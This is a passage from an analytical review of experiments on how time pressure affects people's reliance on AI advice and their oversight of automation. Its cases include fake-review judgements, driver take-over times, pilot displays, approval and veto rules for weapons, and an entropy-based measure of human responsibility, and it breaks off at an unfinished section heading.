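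An appendix to the 2026 paper tests whether people could tell good advice from bad. The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 in the person's final estimate when it was closer to the truth than their first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Part of this difference comes from how the cases were sorted. Advice is more likely to count as good when the first estimate was poor, and people tend to improve on a poor estimate when they look again, with or without an AI. The analysis also pools hurried and unhurried estimates, so it can't show whether hurry makes people worse at telling good advice from bad.

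### Fake reviews and a 30-second timer

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Nikita Haduong and Noah Smith measured whether hurried people could tell good advice from bad. Their 302 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task people get right only about 55% of the time. Participants answered, saw the AI's verdict and answered again. One group saw only the verdict, another also saw highlighting on the words that had counted most towards it, and a third also saw a short justification by ChatGPT. The researchers asked ChatGPT to justify whichever verdict the AI had given, so the wrong verdicts came with reasons as fluent as those for the right ones.

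Everyone judged eight reviews under each of three pay schemes. The baseline scheme paid 50 cents for each correct answer. The penalty scheme also deducted 80 cents for each wrong answer. The timed scheme paid 50 cents only for each correct answer given within 30 seconds.

The table shows how the timer and the penalty changed the study's two rates compared with the baseline. Correct switching means changing a wrong first answer to follow correct advice, and correct keeping means staying with a right first answer when the advice is wrong.

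| Explanation shown | Timer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | Switching little changed, keeping fell | Switching little changed, keeping fell |
| Highlighted words | Both fell | Switching rose, keeping unchanged |
| Written justification | Both fell, significantly | Both fell |

Haduong and Smith conclude that the timer stressed participants and made them rely more on the AI. Greater reliance would explain the fall in correct keeping but not the fall in correct switching. Suppose a person disagrees with the AI on twenty reviews and the AI is right about ten of them. Unhurried, she switches to the AI's answer on four of those ten and on three of the others. If hurry only made her more compliant, she might switch on five and four, so correct switching would rise from 40% to 50% while correct keeping fell from 70% to 60%. If instead she switches on three and four, both rates fall by ten points,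 as they did in the experiment. She still switches seven times out of twenty, but more often when the AI is wrong. On these figures, hurry made people worse at telling when the AI was right, but not more reliant on it.

Some participants did become more reliant on the AI. One described going along with it on timed reviews and looking for typos and missing punctuation on the rest.

The written justifications raised both rates in the baseline scheme, but this benefit vanished under both the timer and the penalty. Under the timer, people may have had too little time to read a justification and compare it with the review. That can't be the whole reason, because under the penalty they spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice. Perhaps any pressure makes people skim a fluent justification or grow suspicious of it. Haduong and Smith favour suspicion as the explanation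 for the penalty scheme, because the justifications often read as generic.

The time limit was at least as long as people usually took. They spent about 30 seconds on a review without the timer and about 20 with it, leaving about ten seconds unused. Their performance fell because they rushed, which the researchers compare to an athlete choking under pressure.

Three things limit what the results can show. The researchers balanced the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half of those people saw, although the model was right 86% of the time on its test set. Following it every time would have been no better than guessing, so greater reliance alone could not have helped. Each person also saw only four wrong verdicts under each scheme and was right at first on about two of them, so the rate at which an individual kept a correct first answer could usually be only 0%, 50% or 100%. Finally,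 the paper's accuracy table has identical figures for all three explanation groups, although the researchers report in the text that written justifications raised accuracy significantly, so the table cannot be used to compare the groups.

### Time to look and time to reconsider

In the review experiment, a single time limit applied to the whole decision. But time pressure while a person forms her own opinion need not have the same effect as time pressure while she weighs the AI's. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) varied the two separately in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*. They limited the initial observation time, before people gave a first response without the AI, and the final decision time, when people considered the AI's suggestion and settled on a joint answer. One task required spatial reasoning, and the other required estimating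 how many things were in a picture.

Participants were more likely to follow the AI when they had more time to make their final decision, the opposite of what one would expect if hurried people relied on it to save effort. The effect of initial observation time depended on the task. Participants tended to stick to their first responses.

This last habit suggests why extra time could increase reliance. Once a person has answered, keeping the answer is quicker than changing it, because to change it she has to take in the advice, find a reason to prefer it and give up a view she has just committed herself to. If she has only a moment, she will probably keep her answer. When the advice comes first, accepting it is quicker than overriding it. Strickland's participants, for example, needed nearly half a second more to reject wrong advice. On this account, people who are short of time are more likely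 to stick with whichever answer is already in place.

Some evidence from outside this experiment fits. Rosbach and colleagues cite research by Karl Ask and Pär Granhag, who found that criminal investigators under time pressure relied more on their existing beliefs and less on outside information. Rosbach and colleagues also cite an experiment by Charvi Rastogi and others on AI-assisted predictions of students' performance, in which people with little time adjusted less from the information they started with, called an anchor. An anchor may be a person's own opinion or the AI's, and hurry would keep people close to either.

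Other evidence doesn't fit. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiments, over-reliance rose slightly under time pressure even when the advice came after a first answer. They did not time the first answer and the reconsideration separately, and they suspect that the result depends on how hurried people were in each. In the face-matching experiment, too, people changed their first answers more often after a short look. But they had unlimited time to reconsider, the condition in which Cao and colleagues found that people follow the AI most.

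Shortening a person's first look at a problem and shortening her time to reconsider can have opposite effects on reliance. If the first look is too brief, she forms a weak opinion and has good reason to take advice. If she has too little time after the advice, she keeps her weak opinion because she can't consider the alternative properly. An experimenter who shortens both may find more reliance, less reliance or no change, depending on which effect is larger.

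### Early or late access to a language model

The tasks discussed so far take seconds. In work that takes minutes, such as reading a set of documents and writing a recommendation, a language model can do some of the reading as well as give an opinion. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested whether the best time to use one depends on how long people have for the task.

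The 393 participants read documents about a decision in civic life. The documents took different sides, and some were more relevant or trustworthy than others. Participants then wrote an essay that recommended a decision and defended it using the documents. Half had 10 minutes, which the researchers call insufficient time, and half had 30. Each half was divided into four groups of about 49 people, who had access to a chatbot in the first third of the time ("early"), in the last third ("late"), throughout or not at all. In the 10-minute groups, early access lasted a little over three minutes, and late access began after nearly seven.

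| | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot early or throughout | Better essays | Worse essays |
| Chatbot late or not at all | Worse essays | Better essays |

Each column compares the groups within one time limit. The extra twenty minutes substantially improved the essays of people who started on their own, but did little for people who had the chatbot from the start. With 30 minutes, those who had it from the start also remembered less of the documents. Participants' later ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups, so people seem not to have noticed how the timing had affected their work.

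The likely reason is that the chatbot may replace part of the reading, much as early advice seemed to replace part of the search in the luggage experiments. With ten minutes, people working alone can't read the documents properly, so they lose little when a chatbot reads for them. With thirty, they could have read the documents themselves and judged which to trust. Zhi and colleagues review earlier experiments in which late access to a language model worked better for learning mathematics and for creative writing, but people in those experiments had enough time.

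This experiment measured the quality of the essays, so it doesn't show whether hurried people accepted more of what the chatbot told them. A person with early access might have used it to find the relevant passages and then written every argument herself, and her essay would count the same as one the chatbot had largely written. The experiment does show that the same use of AI can help a hurried person and harm an unhurried one, so a test run only at a comfortable pace would have led to the wrong advice for people with a deadline.

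### Why the results differ

| Experiment | People | Time compared | When the AI came in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 | 10 seconds or no limit | With the image, two weeks after a first estimate | Slightly more weight on the AI |
| Haduong and Smith | 302 | 30 seconds or no limit | After a first answer | Worse use of advice, clearest with written justifications |
| Cao and colleagues | – | Shorter or longer, in each phase | After a first response | More following with more final time |
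| Zhi and colleagues | 393 | 10 or 30 minutes | Early, late, throughout or never | Early access helped only with little time |

The studies measure effects on different scales, and only the pathology study gives a simple figure for reliance itself, which rose by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the review experiment, a model that combined the timer and the penalty into one coefficient for pressure estimated that correct keeping was about 15% lower under pressure, with a plausible range from 2% to 28%. The essay experiment had only enough people to reliably detect fairly large differences between any two groups, of about 0.6 standard deviations. These results don't suggest that ordinary time limits make careful people accept whatever an AI tells them.

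The studies disagree partly because they ask for different kinds of answer. A pathologist who gives a percentage can move a point or two towards the AI's estimate, which is a measurable shift. When someone must call a review genuine or fake, slightly more influence from the advice changes the answer only if they were already close to switching. In yes-or-no judgements, small effects of time pressure should therefore be harder to detect than in estimates, and should also matter less.

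The quality of the advice also differed. The pathologists reduced their errors by using the AI, whereas the people judging reviews had an adviser that was no better than chance. Relying more on the AI makes sense only in the first case, and an experiment with a single level of accuracy can't show whether hurried people notice how good the advice is. In a thesis at Utrecht University, van Rossum (2025) varied the accuracy. Her 74 participants judged patterns resembling QR codes, either under time pressure or with sufficient time. Their advice came from either an AI or a person and was right either 60% or 80% of the time. By the rule for the ideal officer, advice that is right 80% of the time should get more than three times the weight, in log odds, of advice that is right 60% of the time. Hurried people who followed advice only to save effort would ignore that difference.

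The effect of a time limit also depends, though not in a simple way, on whether people need more time than it allows. The ten-second limit in the pathology study was too short for nearly everyone, and reliance rose a little. The 30-second limit in the review experiment gave people about as much time as they needed, yet they rushed and used the advice worse. A limit can apparently do harm by making people hurry more than it requires, so it can affect even those who finish early.

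These limits all differ somewhat from the time pressure in a pathologist's day. As Rosbach and colleagues point out, her deadline comes from the number of samples waiting, not from a countdown on each one. She can accept the AI's figure on an easy slide and spend the time she saves on a hard one. Her average reliance on the AI might then rise even as she pays more attention to the difficult cases, where its mistakes may do most harm. A separate timer for every image prevents her from moving time between slides in this way.

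## What happens when the time to act is short?

In most of the experiments described so far, people answered with a key press, so acting took almost no time. A driver who gets a warning may have to put down a phone, take the wheel and change lanes, which can take several seconds.

### Splitting the time budget

Suppose a car is driving itself on a motorway while its driver reads a magazine. The car detects a stationary lorry in its lane and sounds a warning seven seconds before it would hit the lorry. The driver takes one second to notice the warning and look up. Taking the wheel and steering into the next lane takes another 2.5 seconds. That leaves 7 − 1 − 2.5 = 3.5 seconds to decide what to do.

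If a driver has 3.5 seconds to respond to a warning but needs 1.3 seconds to put down her phone, she has only 2.2 seconds to decide. If she could judge whether the next lane is free with a d′ of 2.0 given the full 3.5 seconds, the square-root rule predicts that her d′ would fall to about 1.6 and her accuracy from 84% to 79%. A slower action therefore weakens her evidence just as a tighter decision limit does, and gives her the same reason to rely on an aid. The detection experiments varied the time for looking or deciding, not the time for acting, so they do not test this prediction directly.

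Each possible action also has its own deadline. If changing lanes takes 2.5 seconds, she has to choose it within 4.5 seconds of the warning. If braking hard takes two seconds, she has five seconds to choose braking. A driver who watches her mirror for 4.8 seconds to check the next lane will have too little time left to move into it, even if it is free.

An operator can't know exactly how long her action will take, so waiting is risky. Suppose she would choose correctly 80% of the time if she decided now, and 90% of the time if she looked for another second. If the extra second makes her action too late one time in five, she succeeds only 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time by waiting, so she should decide now.

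Consulting an aid takes time too. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with 25 American ambulance and emergency staff, reviews earlier findings that people in medical emergencies often disregard tools they consider cumbersome or slow. Time pressure can therefore lead people to ignore an aid even if its advice is good.

### Taking over from an automated car

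Researchers have studied this split most in driving. At level 3 automation, the driver may do other things until the car asks her to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments, nearly all in simulators, with 4,556 participants. It measured take-over time from the request, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which the car counted down from 60 seconds.

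Take-over time includes noticing the request to take over, understanding the situation, choosing a response, and moving the hands and feet into position. It ends when the driver first intervenes, before she has finished steering round an obstacle such as a lorry. It is therefore longer than her decision time but shorter than the time she needs to reach safety.

By comparing pairs of conditions within the same experiment, Zhang and colleagues estimated what makes people slower or faster.

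| Change | Effect on average take-over time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Reading or watching something without holding it | +0.29 s |
| Having taken over once before | −1.00 s |
| Getting a request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Hearing the request instead of only seeing it | −1.41 s |

The figure for hearing the request comes from five or fewer studies. It probably reflects faster noticing, since a driver looking at a magazine can miss a light. The large difference between holding a device and only looking at one suggests that much of the delay comes from freeing the hands, which is action time. Some of the delay may also come from reluctance to put down the phone, and the researchers note that these experiments don't separate how fast drivers can take over from how fast they want to.

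The effect of the time budget shows why that distinction matters. Zhang and colleagues cite a review by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton that gives the average take-over times for the four most common budgets.

| Time budget | Average take-over time | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

With the longest budget, drivers had four more seconds than with the shortest, and they took 1.9 seconds longer to intervene. The averages come from different experiments, so the budget may not explain the whole difference. Still, a short take-over time doesn't show that a driver needed little time, because she may have hurried and decided on less evidence. Zhang and colleagues cite another review, of eleven studies, which found that longer budgets led to slower but better take-overs. It concluded that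 less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver.

Average take-over times also hide the drivers most at risk. Drivers varied more in conditions with longer average times (the correlation between the mean and the standard deviation was 0.82). In *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), a set of lecture slides, Martens and Zhang warn that individual drivers could have been much slower than the averages and that collisions are outliers. *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, in The Engineer, reports the same concern from Stanton, who worked with Eriksson to test 26 drivers and wants designers to allow for the full range of response times.

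### The ten-second rule

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2022) sets rules for cars that keep themselves in lane on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. When the car can't continue, it has to issue a "transition demand" with a light and either a sound or a vibration, and strengthen the warning within four seconds. If the driver hasn't taken over ten seconds after the demand starts, the car may begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre", switching on its hazard lights and slowing to a stop. After a severe failure, it may start this manoeuvre at once.

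For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the demand has to come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there. At 60 km/h, the speed limit in this version, the car covers 167 metres in ten seconds and needs another 35 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, so it has to warn the driver about 200 metres ahead. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, records an amendment adopted that year to raise the limit to 130 km/h. At that speed, with the same ten seconds and braking, the distance would be about 520 metres. For an unforeseen event, the car has to warn the driver as soon as it detects the problem.

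The Department for Transport's *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a British report published in January 2025, raises doubts about whether the ten-second rule gives drivers enough time, even though ten seconds is more than three times the average take-over time. According to the Institute of Transport Administration's *DfT concern over 10-second rule for all-lane keeping systems* (2025), the researchers put 97 people in simulators and gave them things to do, such as reading or playing a game on a phone. The car then prompted them to take over before roadworks or congestion. Some took longer than ten seconds, either because they were slow or because they put things away carefully.

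The drivers who took back control fastest were not necessarily the safest. People using mobile phones took over more quickly, but they often carried on using the phone and may not have fully understood what they had to do. Participants rarely checked their mirrors after the request to take over. These drivers acted first and decided afterwards. This can leave a driver worse off than if she had taken longer, because by then the car is no longer driving for her while she works out what is happening.

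The British government argued in a letter to a member of the House of Lords, *Automated Vehicles Bill Committee* (2024), that the right minimum period depends on how people use the car, so its bill set no fixed period. In October 2025 the department announced a contract to analyse further simulator experiments (*Non Driving Related Activities*, 2025).

### Advice that states the problem and advice that states the remedy

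Aircraft advise pilots on more than when to take over. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared two displays that advised pilots about ice on the aircraft. A status display showed what was wrong, and a command display showed what to do. Nine pilots used each display, and nine others had neither. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches, and the researchers varied whether the aid was accurate, how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

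Accurate advice from either a status display or a command display helped pilots handle the ice. Pilots who got inaccurate advice did worse than pilots who had no aid, especially with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

A command display saves more time, because the pilot doesn't have to diagnose the problem or choose a response. But when the advice is wrong, she also loses the time in which she would have noticed the error. A pilot who reads only that the tail is icing up still has to work out a response, and while doing so may notice that the diagnosis doesn't fit how the aircraft is behaving.

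A command display can give better average performance than a status display without being perfectly reliable. Suppose pilots handle 90% of cases well after a correct command and 40% after a wrong one, compared with 85% and 60% for a status display. If the aid is right with probability p, the command display does better on average when 90p + 40(1 − p) is greater than 85p + 60(1 − p), which is true when p is above 0.8. With an aid that is right 95% of the time, commands would give better results on average but worse results when the aid is wrong. Someone who fears a crash more than several small errors could still prefer the status display.

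The experiment shows the harm wrong advice does in an urgent task, but it doesn't compare long and short time limits. With less time, the pilot has less chance to work out the response herself or catch a wrong command, so correct commands should help more and wrong ones should do more harm. The net effect would depend on how often the aid is right.

### Approving each action

Designers often try to keep people in control by having automation propose each action and wait for approval, an arrangement called management by consent. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested whether pilots can give informed approval. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict, in which either an instruction contained goals that couldn't both be met or the aircraft's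 automated systems carried out an instruction inappropriately.

Pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so didn't stop the automation. They were particularly bad at detecting conflicts in how the automation would carry out an instruction, most often when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute the difficulty to poor feedback and to pilots' trouble predicting what the system would do next.

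Approving a suggestion takes less time than checking it. A pilot may need half a second to press the key that accepts a change of route, but thirty seconds to work out how the new route affects her altitude and speed. If she has only ten seconds, she can accept the change but can't finish checking it. If she takes the full thirty seconds, the aircraft may pass the point at which it should have begun to descend.

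The pilots were experienced professionals with the authority to refuse, so the result is strong evidence that formal authority isn't enough. Approval may still be useful, since they may have caught some conflicts that the automation would otherwise have acted on.

### Planning missile strikes

Automation can also shorten the work that follows a decision. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009) had people act as strike planners, matching missiles to missions with the help of an automated tool. Towards the end of the session, the researchers changed the time requirements to create pressure, expecting planners to rely more on the automation to cope with the extra work.

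Planners used the automation significantly more often under time pressure, but the researchers found no statistically significant change in how planners approached the problem. The two results are compatible if planners used the tool more often for the same purposes.

More calls to a tool don't necessarily mean more reliance, in the sense of accepting its output. Suppose a planner takes 60 seconds to enter a set of matches by hand, and the tool does it in five. If she spends 30 of the 55 seconds she saves checking the result, she may be exercising more judgement than before. Or she may accept it unread and call the tool again for the next mission. The number of calls would be the same in both cases.

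The time pressure also came at the end, when planners had more practice with the tool, and practice alone could have led them to use it more. The lack of a significant shift in strategy is weak evidence that strategies stayed the same, especially since the study may have been able to detect only a large shift.

### When time runs out

The deadline for an action may pass before anyone can approve or refuse it. What happens then depends on the rule built into the system. In the two versions of the weapon system described earlier, the operator "in the loop" works under an approval rule, and the operator "on the loop" works under a veto rule.

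| If no one decides in time | The proposed action was right | The proposed action was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rule | A needed action doesn't happen | Nothing happens, which is correct |
| Veto rule | The needed action happens | The wrong action happens |

Suppose a system proposes 100 actions, 90 right and 10 wrong. The operator judges correctly whenever she has enough time, but she runs out of time on 40 proposals, 36 right and 4 wrong. Under the approval rule, she misses 36 right actions and allows no wrong ones. Under the veto rule, all 90 right actions happen, but so do 4 wrong ones. The veto rule is therefore better if a wrong action does less than nine times as much harm as a missed one.

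The ratio stays at nine however many decisions are unfinished, as long as the unfinished cases resemble the rest. Shortening the time then means that the choice of rule affects more cases, but it doesn't change which rule is better. But people tend to take longer to reject a proposal than to accept one, as Strickland's participants did with wrong advice. If the 40 unfinished cases include all 10 wrong proposals, the ratio falls from nine to three. Every wrong action then goes ahead under the veto rule, just as it would without an operator.

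The approval rule protects people only if a hurried operator withholds approval. If she approves everything to keep up, all 100 actions happen, and each is recorded as approved by a person. Under the veto rule, the record is also ambiguous, because silence may mean that she agreed or that she was still thinking.

The rules also require different amounts of work. If 90 of every 100 proposals are right, an operator who has time for them all presses a key 90 times under the approval rule and ten times under the veto rule. Where each action takes time, the veto rule leaves more time for deciding, but the operator has to be able to stop the system quickly. Olson (2000), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes the crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya in 1994. The copilot accidentally switched on a mode that made the aircraft climb away from the runway. The pilots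 kept trying to land without realising that the autopilot was working against them, and at that time pushing on the controls did not override it. The aircraft stalled, and 264 people died.

Some systems can avoid both kinds of failure by defaulting to a safe state. Under the UN regulation, a driver's failure to respond counts as neither approval nor veto, and the car stops in its lane. An airport belt could similarly send every undecided bag to the search table, though this would lengthen queues. An aircraft on its final approach can't stop and wait, so its designers have to decide which failure is worse.

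### Whether a person without time has control

In military ethics and law, many people argue that weapons should stay under "meaningful human control", which requires a person to be able to judge and intervene, not just be present. Most of that debate concerns weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) extend the requirement to AI systems that only advise. They argue that one reason for having a person decide is to catch the machine's failures. Someone with no time to check can't do this, so her approval gives only an appearance of control.

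Amoroso and colleagues distinguish inherent from induced shortages of time. A nuclear attack warning is an inherent case, because a missile usually takes less than 30 minutes to arrive. Supporters of AI in early-warning systems say that faster detection would give leaders more time to think. Amoroso and colleagues reply that someone would have to check the AI's output, which could use up the time saved. An AI that is accurate on average can still be wrong about a particular launch, can make mistakes that people would not, and may not give reasons that people can understand.

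Suppose a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive and human analysts need five minutes to confirm a launch, leaving 20 for the decision. If an AI detects the launch in one minute but officers need six to check the result, they have 18 minutes left. If the check takes two minutes, they have 22. The AI leaves more time for the decision only if checking takes less than four minutes. Amoroso and colleagues give no figures for detection or checking, and claim only that checking may cancel the gain. Their argument is a reason to measure the checking time before relying on the AI to provide extra time.

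Amoroso and colleagues' example of an induced shortage of time is the Israeli army's alleged use of AI to identify bombing targets in Gaza. The magazines +972 and Local Call reported this, relying on anonymous sources. One source said that reviewers typically spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the target was a man. The magazines also reported that the system was wrong about 10% of the time, including by selecting people with little or no connection to armed groups. At that pace, a reviewer would check 180 targets an hour, about 18 of them mistakes. Checking that a target is male would catch very few of these, however careful the reviewer was. Another source described pressure from superiors to approve more targets. Amoroso and colleagues conclude that commanders had created the shortage by setting a pace to match the machine.

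The Olson and Sarter experiment supports the general claim that people under time pressure approve actions they should have stopped. But it doesn't follow that people must always have time to decide, because some defences have to act faster than anyone can. The UN regulation requires a self-driving car to brake or swerve by itself when a collision is imminent. If another car cuts in, the system has to avoid hitting it whenever the time to collision is more than

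v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the closing speed in metres per second, provided that the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The first term allows for braking at 6 metres per second squared. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds. Even in the most urgent experiments that Zhang and colleagues analysed, drivers took 2.25 seconds on average to intervene. An approval rule would guarantee a crash, and a veto would come too late. The regulation even allows the car to delay handing back control until the danger has passed, and to suppress a driver's input that would itself cause a collision.

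People can still control such a system by deciding beforehand where and when it may operate. The regulation confines the car to roads with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Amoroso and colleagues cite the International Committee of the Red Cross, which similarly calls for limits on the duration, scope and scale of autonomous weapons' use. This works best when designers can foresee the situations that will arise, and less well for judging whether a particular person is a combatant, which depends on facts about that person.

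The case for fast automatic defence also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Braking for no reason usually does little harm compared with a collision, so a system that brakes without asking can be justified even if it is sometimes wrong. A mistaken nuclear launch would be catastrophic and irreversible, so the approval rule is safer there even though time is short. Bombing a person on a list may also be irreversible, but unless he is about to attack or escape, no deadline forces the reviewer to decide in 20 seconds. An enemy who decides faster may create a real deadline during an exchange of fire, as some commanders would argue, but that doesn't explain why a reviewer should have to approve a prepared list as fast as a computer produced it.

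## How is human responsibility for an aided decision measured, and how does time enter?

A reviewer with 20 seconds to approve a bombing target has the formal duty to decide but may contribute almost nothing to the decision. Douer and Meyer's model measures that contribution by how well someone who knew only the aid's output could predict what the person did. The worse the prediction, the larger the person's share.

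### Uncertainty as a measure of contribution

An older definition, by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, deals with one event at a time. A person's responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes, mainly in what other people did, that would make her action decisive. In a five-to-nil vote, two others would have to switch before any one vote decided the outcome, so each voter scores 1/3. The airport officer's key press always decides what happens to the bag, so she would score 1 every time, even if she copied the aid. Douer and Meyer wanted a measure that averages over many decisions and allows for chance.

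They use entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. If the officer searches a share p of all bags, the entropy of her choice X is

H(X) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

If she searches half of them, the entropy of her choice is one bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. If she searches one in ten, it is 0.47 bits, because anyone who guessed "not searched" would usually be right.

The conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty that remains about her choice once we know the aid's output Y. To find it, we calculate the entropy separately for bags with and without a red frame, then average the two according to how common each kind is. Her responsibility is

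H(X|Y) / H(X).

The responsibility measure is 0 if the frame completely determines her choice, and 1 if knowing the frame doesn't help us predict it at all.

The numerator can also be written as H(X,Y) − H(Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the four combinations of frame and choice. Douer and Meyer's preprint on their experiments misprints H(Y) as H(X) in this expression. Subtracting H(X) would give the uncertainty about the aid's output given her choice, which equals the numerator only in special cases, such as when she and the aid flag bags equally often.

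Douer and Meyer calculate a theoretical value for responsibility by assuming that the person makes the best use of the aid, with a separate cutoff for each of its outputs. Responsibility then rises with the person's d′ and falls with the aid's. It is below 20% when the aid's d′ is more than double the person's, and close to zero when the aid's d′ is more than triple. If person and aid are equally good, responsibility is 40% to 60% when both are accurate. It is 60% to 80% when both are poor, because a poor aid gives the person little reason to change her mind.

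### Predicted and measured shares

Douer and Meyer tested these predictions with their quality-inspection task. In the first experiment, 60 students worked with a poor aid (d′ of 1) and a good one (d′ of 2.3). Half of the students saw rectangles that were hard to tell apart, which gave them a d′ of 1, and the other half saw easier ones, which gave them a d′ of 2.3. Everyone judged 100 items with each aid, and the first 50 were mainly for practice.

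In the second experiment, 30 students with a d′ of 1 used two aids that both had a d′ of 2.3. One had a criterion that suited the students' payoffs. The other flagged 99.6% of defective items but also 65% of good ones. Its flags were right about half the time, so the students had to judge most items themselves, although the aid was far better than they were at telling good items from defective ones.

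| Person's d′ | Aid | Theoretical responsibility | Measured responsibility | Own rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 2.3 | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 2.3 | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 1 | Good (second experiment) | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 1 | Good, but flags too readily | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Theoretical and measured values have a correlation of 0.98 across the six rows, but they differ systematically. A straight line through the six points rises by only about 0.6 points of measured responsibility for each theoretical point, and the weak inspectors with a good aid scored more than 30 points too high. Their behaviour was closer to the ideal than that score suggests. The ideal lines imply that they should have disagreed with the aid on about 1.5% of items, while the lines they used imply nearly 10%. Entropy rises steeply when disagreements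 are rare, so a few extra ones have a large effect on the score.

Douer and Meyer conclude that the weak inspectors overestimated their own abilities, but the students' ratings don't fit this well. In the second experiment, the students rated the well-matched aid's ability to tell items apart at 5.9 out of 7 and their own at 4.1. They seem to have known that the aid was better and still moved their decision thresholds too little, as people usually do.

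The ratings in the last column average the answers to three questions about how much participants had used and needed the aid. They correlated closely with measured responsibility (0.94 across the six averages). But they were linked most strongly to how good participants thought the aid was, and less strongly to what participants had actually contributed. Part of the link with participants' opinion of the aid may arise because they answered all of these questions on one form, and a person who has just called an aid accurate will probably also say that she relied on it.

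### Judging oneself and judging others

On the same form, participants rated the statement that "a human remains responsible" when aided by the system. They rated it higher than their own contribution. With the good aid in the first experiment, for example, the weak inspectors gave 4.3 for another person and 2.5 for themselves. Douer and Meyer normalised the two sets of ratings, found that they nearly matched, and concluded that people judge others much as they judge themselves.

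That conclusion is too strong. The second experiment had only two aids, so there were only two average ratings for oneself (2.3 and 4.2) and two for another person (4.0 and 5.2). The paper reports that the two sets became identical after normalising. This can happen only if normalising removes both the level and the spread, and then any two pairs that rise in the same direction will match. The result shows that both ratings went up with the same aid, but not whether people hold others more responsible than themselves. The raw numbers don't settle this either, because one set of questions was about using the aid and the other was about remaining responsible.

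Douer and Meyer (2020) studied this question with pairs of participants in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*. One member of each pair, the "actor", worked with the system while the other observed. The researchers compared how actors and observers assessed the actor's abilities, the system's abilities and the actor's responsibility. Both people can judge the same decisions in this design, so a difference in wording needn't affect the comparison.

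### A false alarm in a dairy

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to a cheese factory in Israel. A sensor in each of its 30 milk containers signals when the container is empty, and the control-room operator then presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month a sensor fails and reports a full container as empty. If the operator flushes that container, the detergent ruins the milk.

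Each container runs empty about 4.8 times a day, so an alert is right 99.975% of the time. The operators thought they could tell from memory whether a container was empty about nine times in ten. Suppose an alert sounds and the operator believes the container still holds milk. The chance that the alert is false is still only 0.22%, because the aid is so reliable. Flushing a container that holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, so the expected loss from obeying is about 11 shekels. Climbing up to look takes 15 minutes and delays production, which costs 750 shekels. The operator should therefore always obey. The alert then completely determines what he does, so his responsibility is zero.

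Time enters this calculation because the operator's own check takes 15 minutes and costs 50 shekels a minute. At that rate, a check would be worthwhile here only if it took less than about 14 seconds. A camera inside the container could make it that quick. The operator would then have good reason to look when he had doubts, and his responsibility would no longer be zero.

Douer and colleagues described three incidents to five people at the factory. In the most serious, the operator obeyed a false alert and the factory lost milk worth 10,000 shekels. The control-room operator among the five thought this was mostly the right thing to do and gave the worker little responsibility. The shift supervisor held the worker fully responsible, and the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker gave similar scores. The researchers compare this to the "fundamental attribution error", the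 habit of explaining other people's actions by their character rather than their situation. They call the five answers anecdotal.

The managers may also have been partly right. In the story, the supervisor had filled that container half an hour earlier, and a full container lasts about four hours, so he would have known at once that the alert was false. The managers blamed the operator for not calling him, an option that the calculation leaves out. They were judging what the operator could have found out, while the model gives the average contribution of someone who has only the alert and his own memory.

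Outsiders' ratings of human and AI responsibility also don't add up to a fixed total. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, participants judged a driver and an AI assistant after a crash. When the assistant was active, they rated the driver's responsibility about half a standard deviation lower and the assistant's almost a full standard deviation higher. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* used 300 responses to stories about legal decisions. Respondents assigned less responsibility to a fictional reviewer when the AI had a larger role, but the stories also stated how much authority the reviewer had, so the drop can't be attributed to the AI's role alone.

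### The officer's score under two time limits

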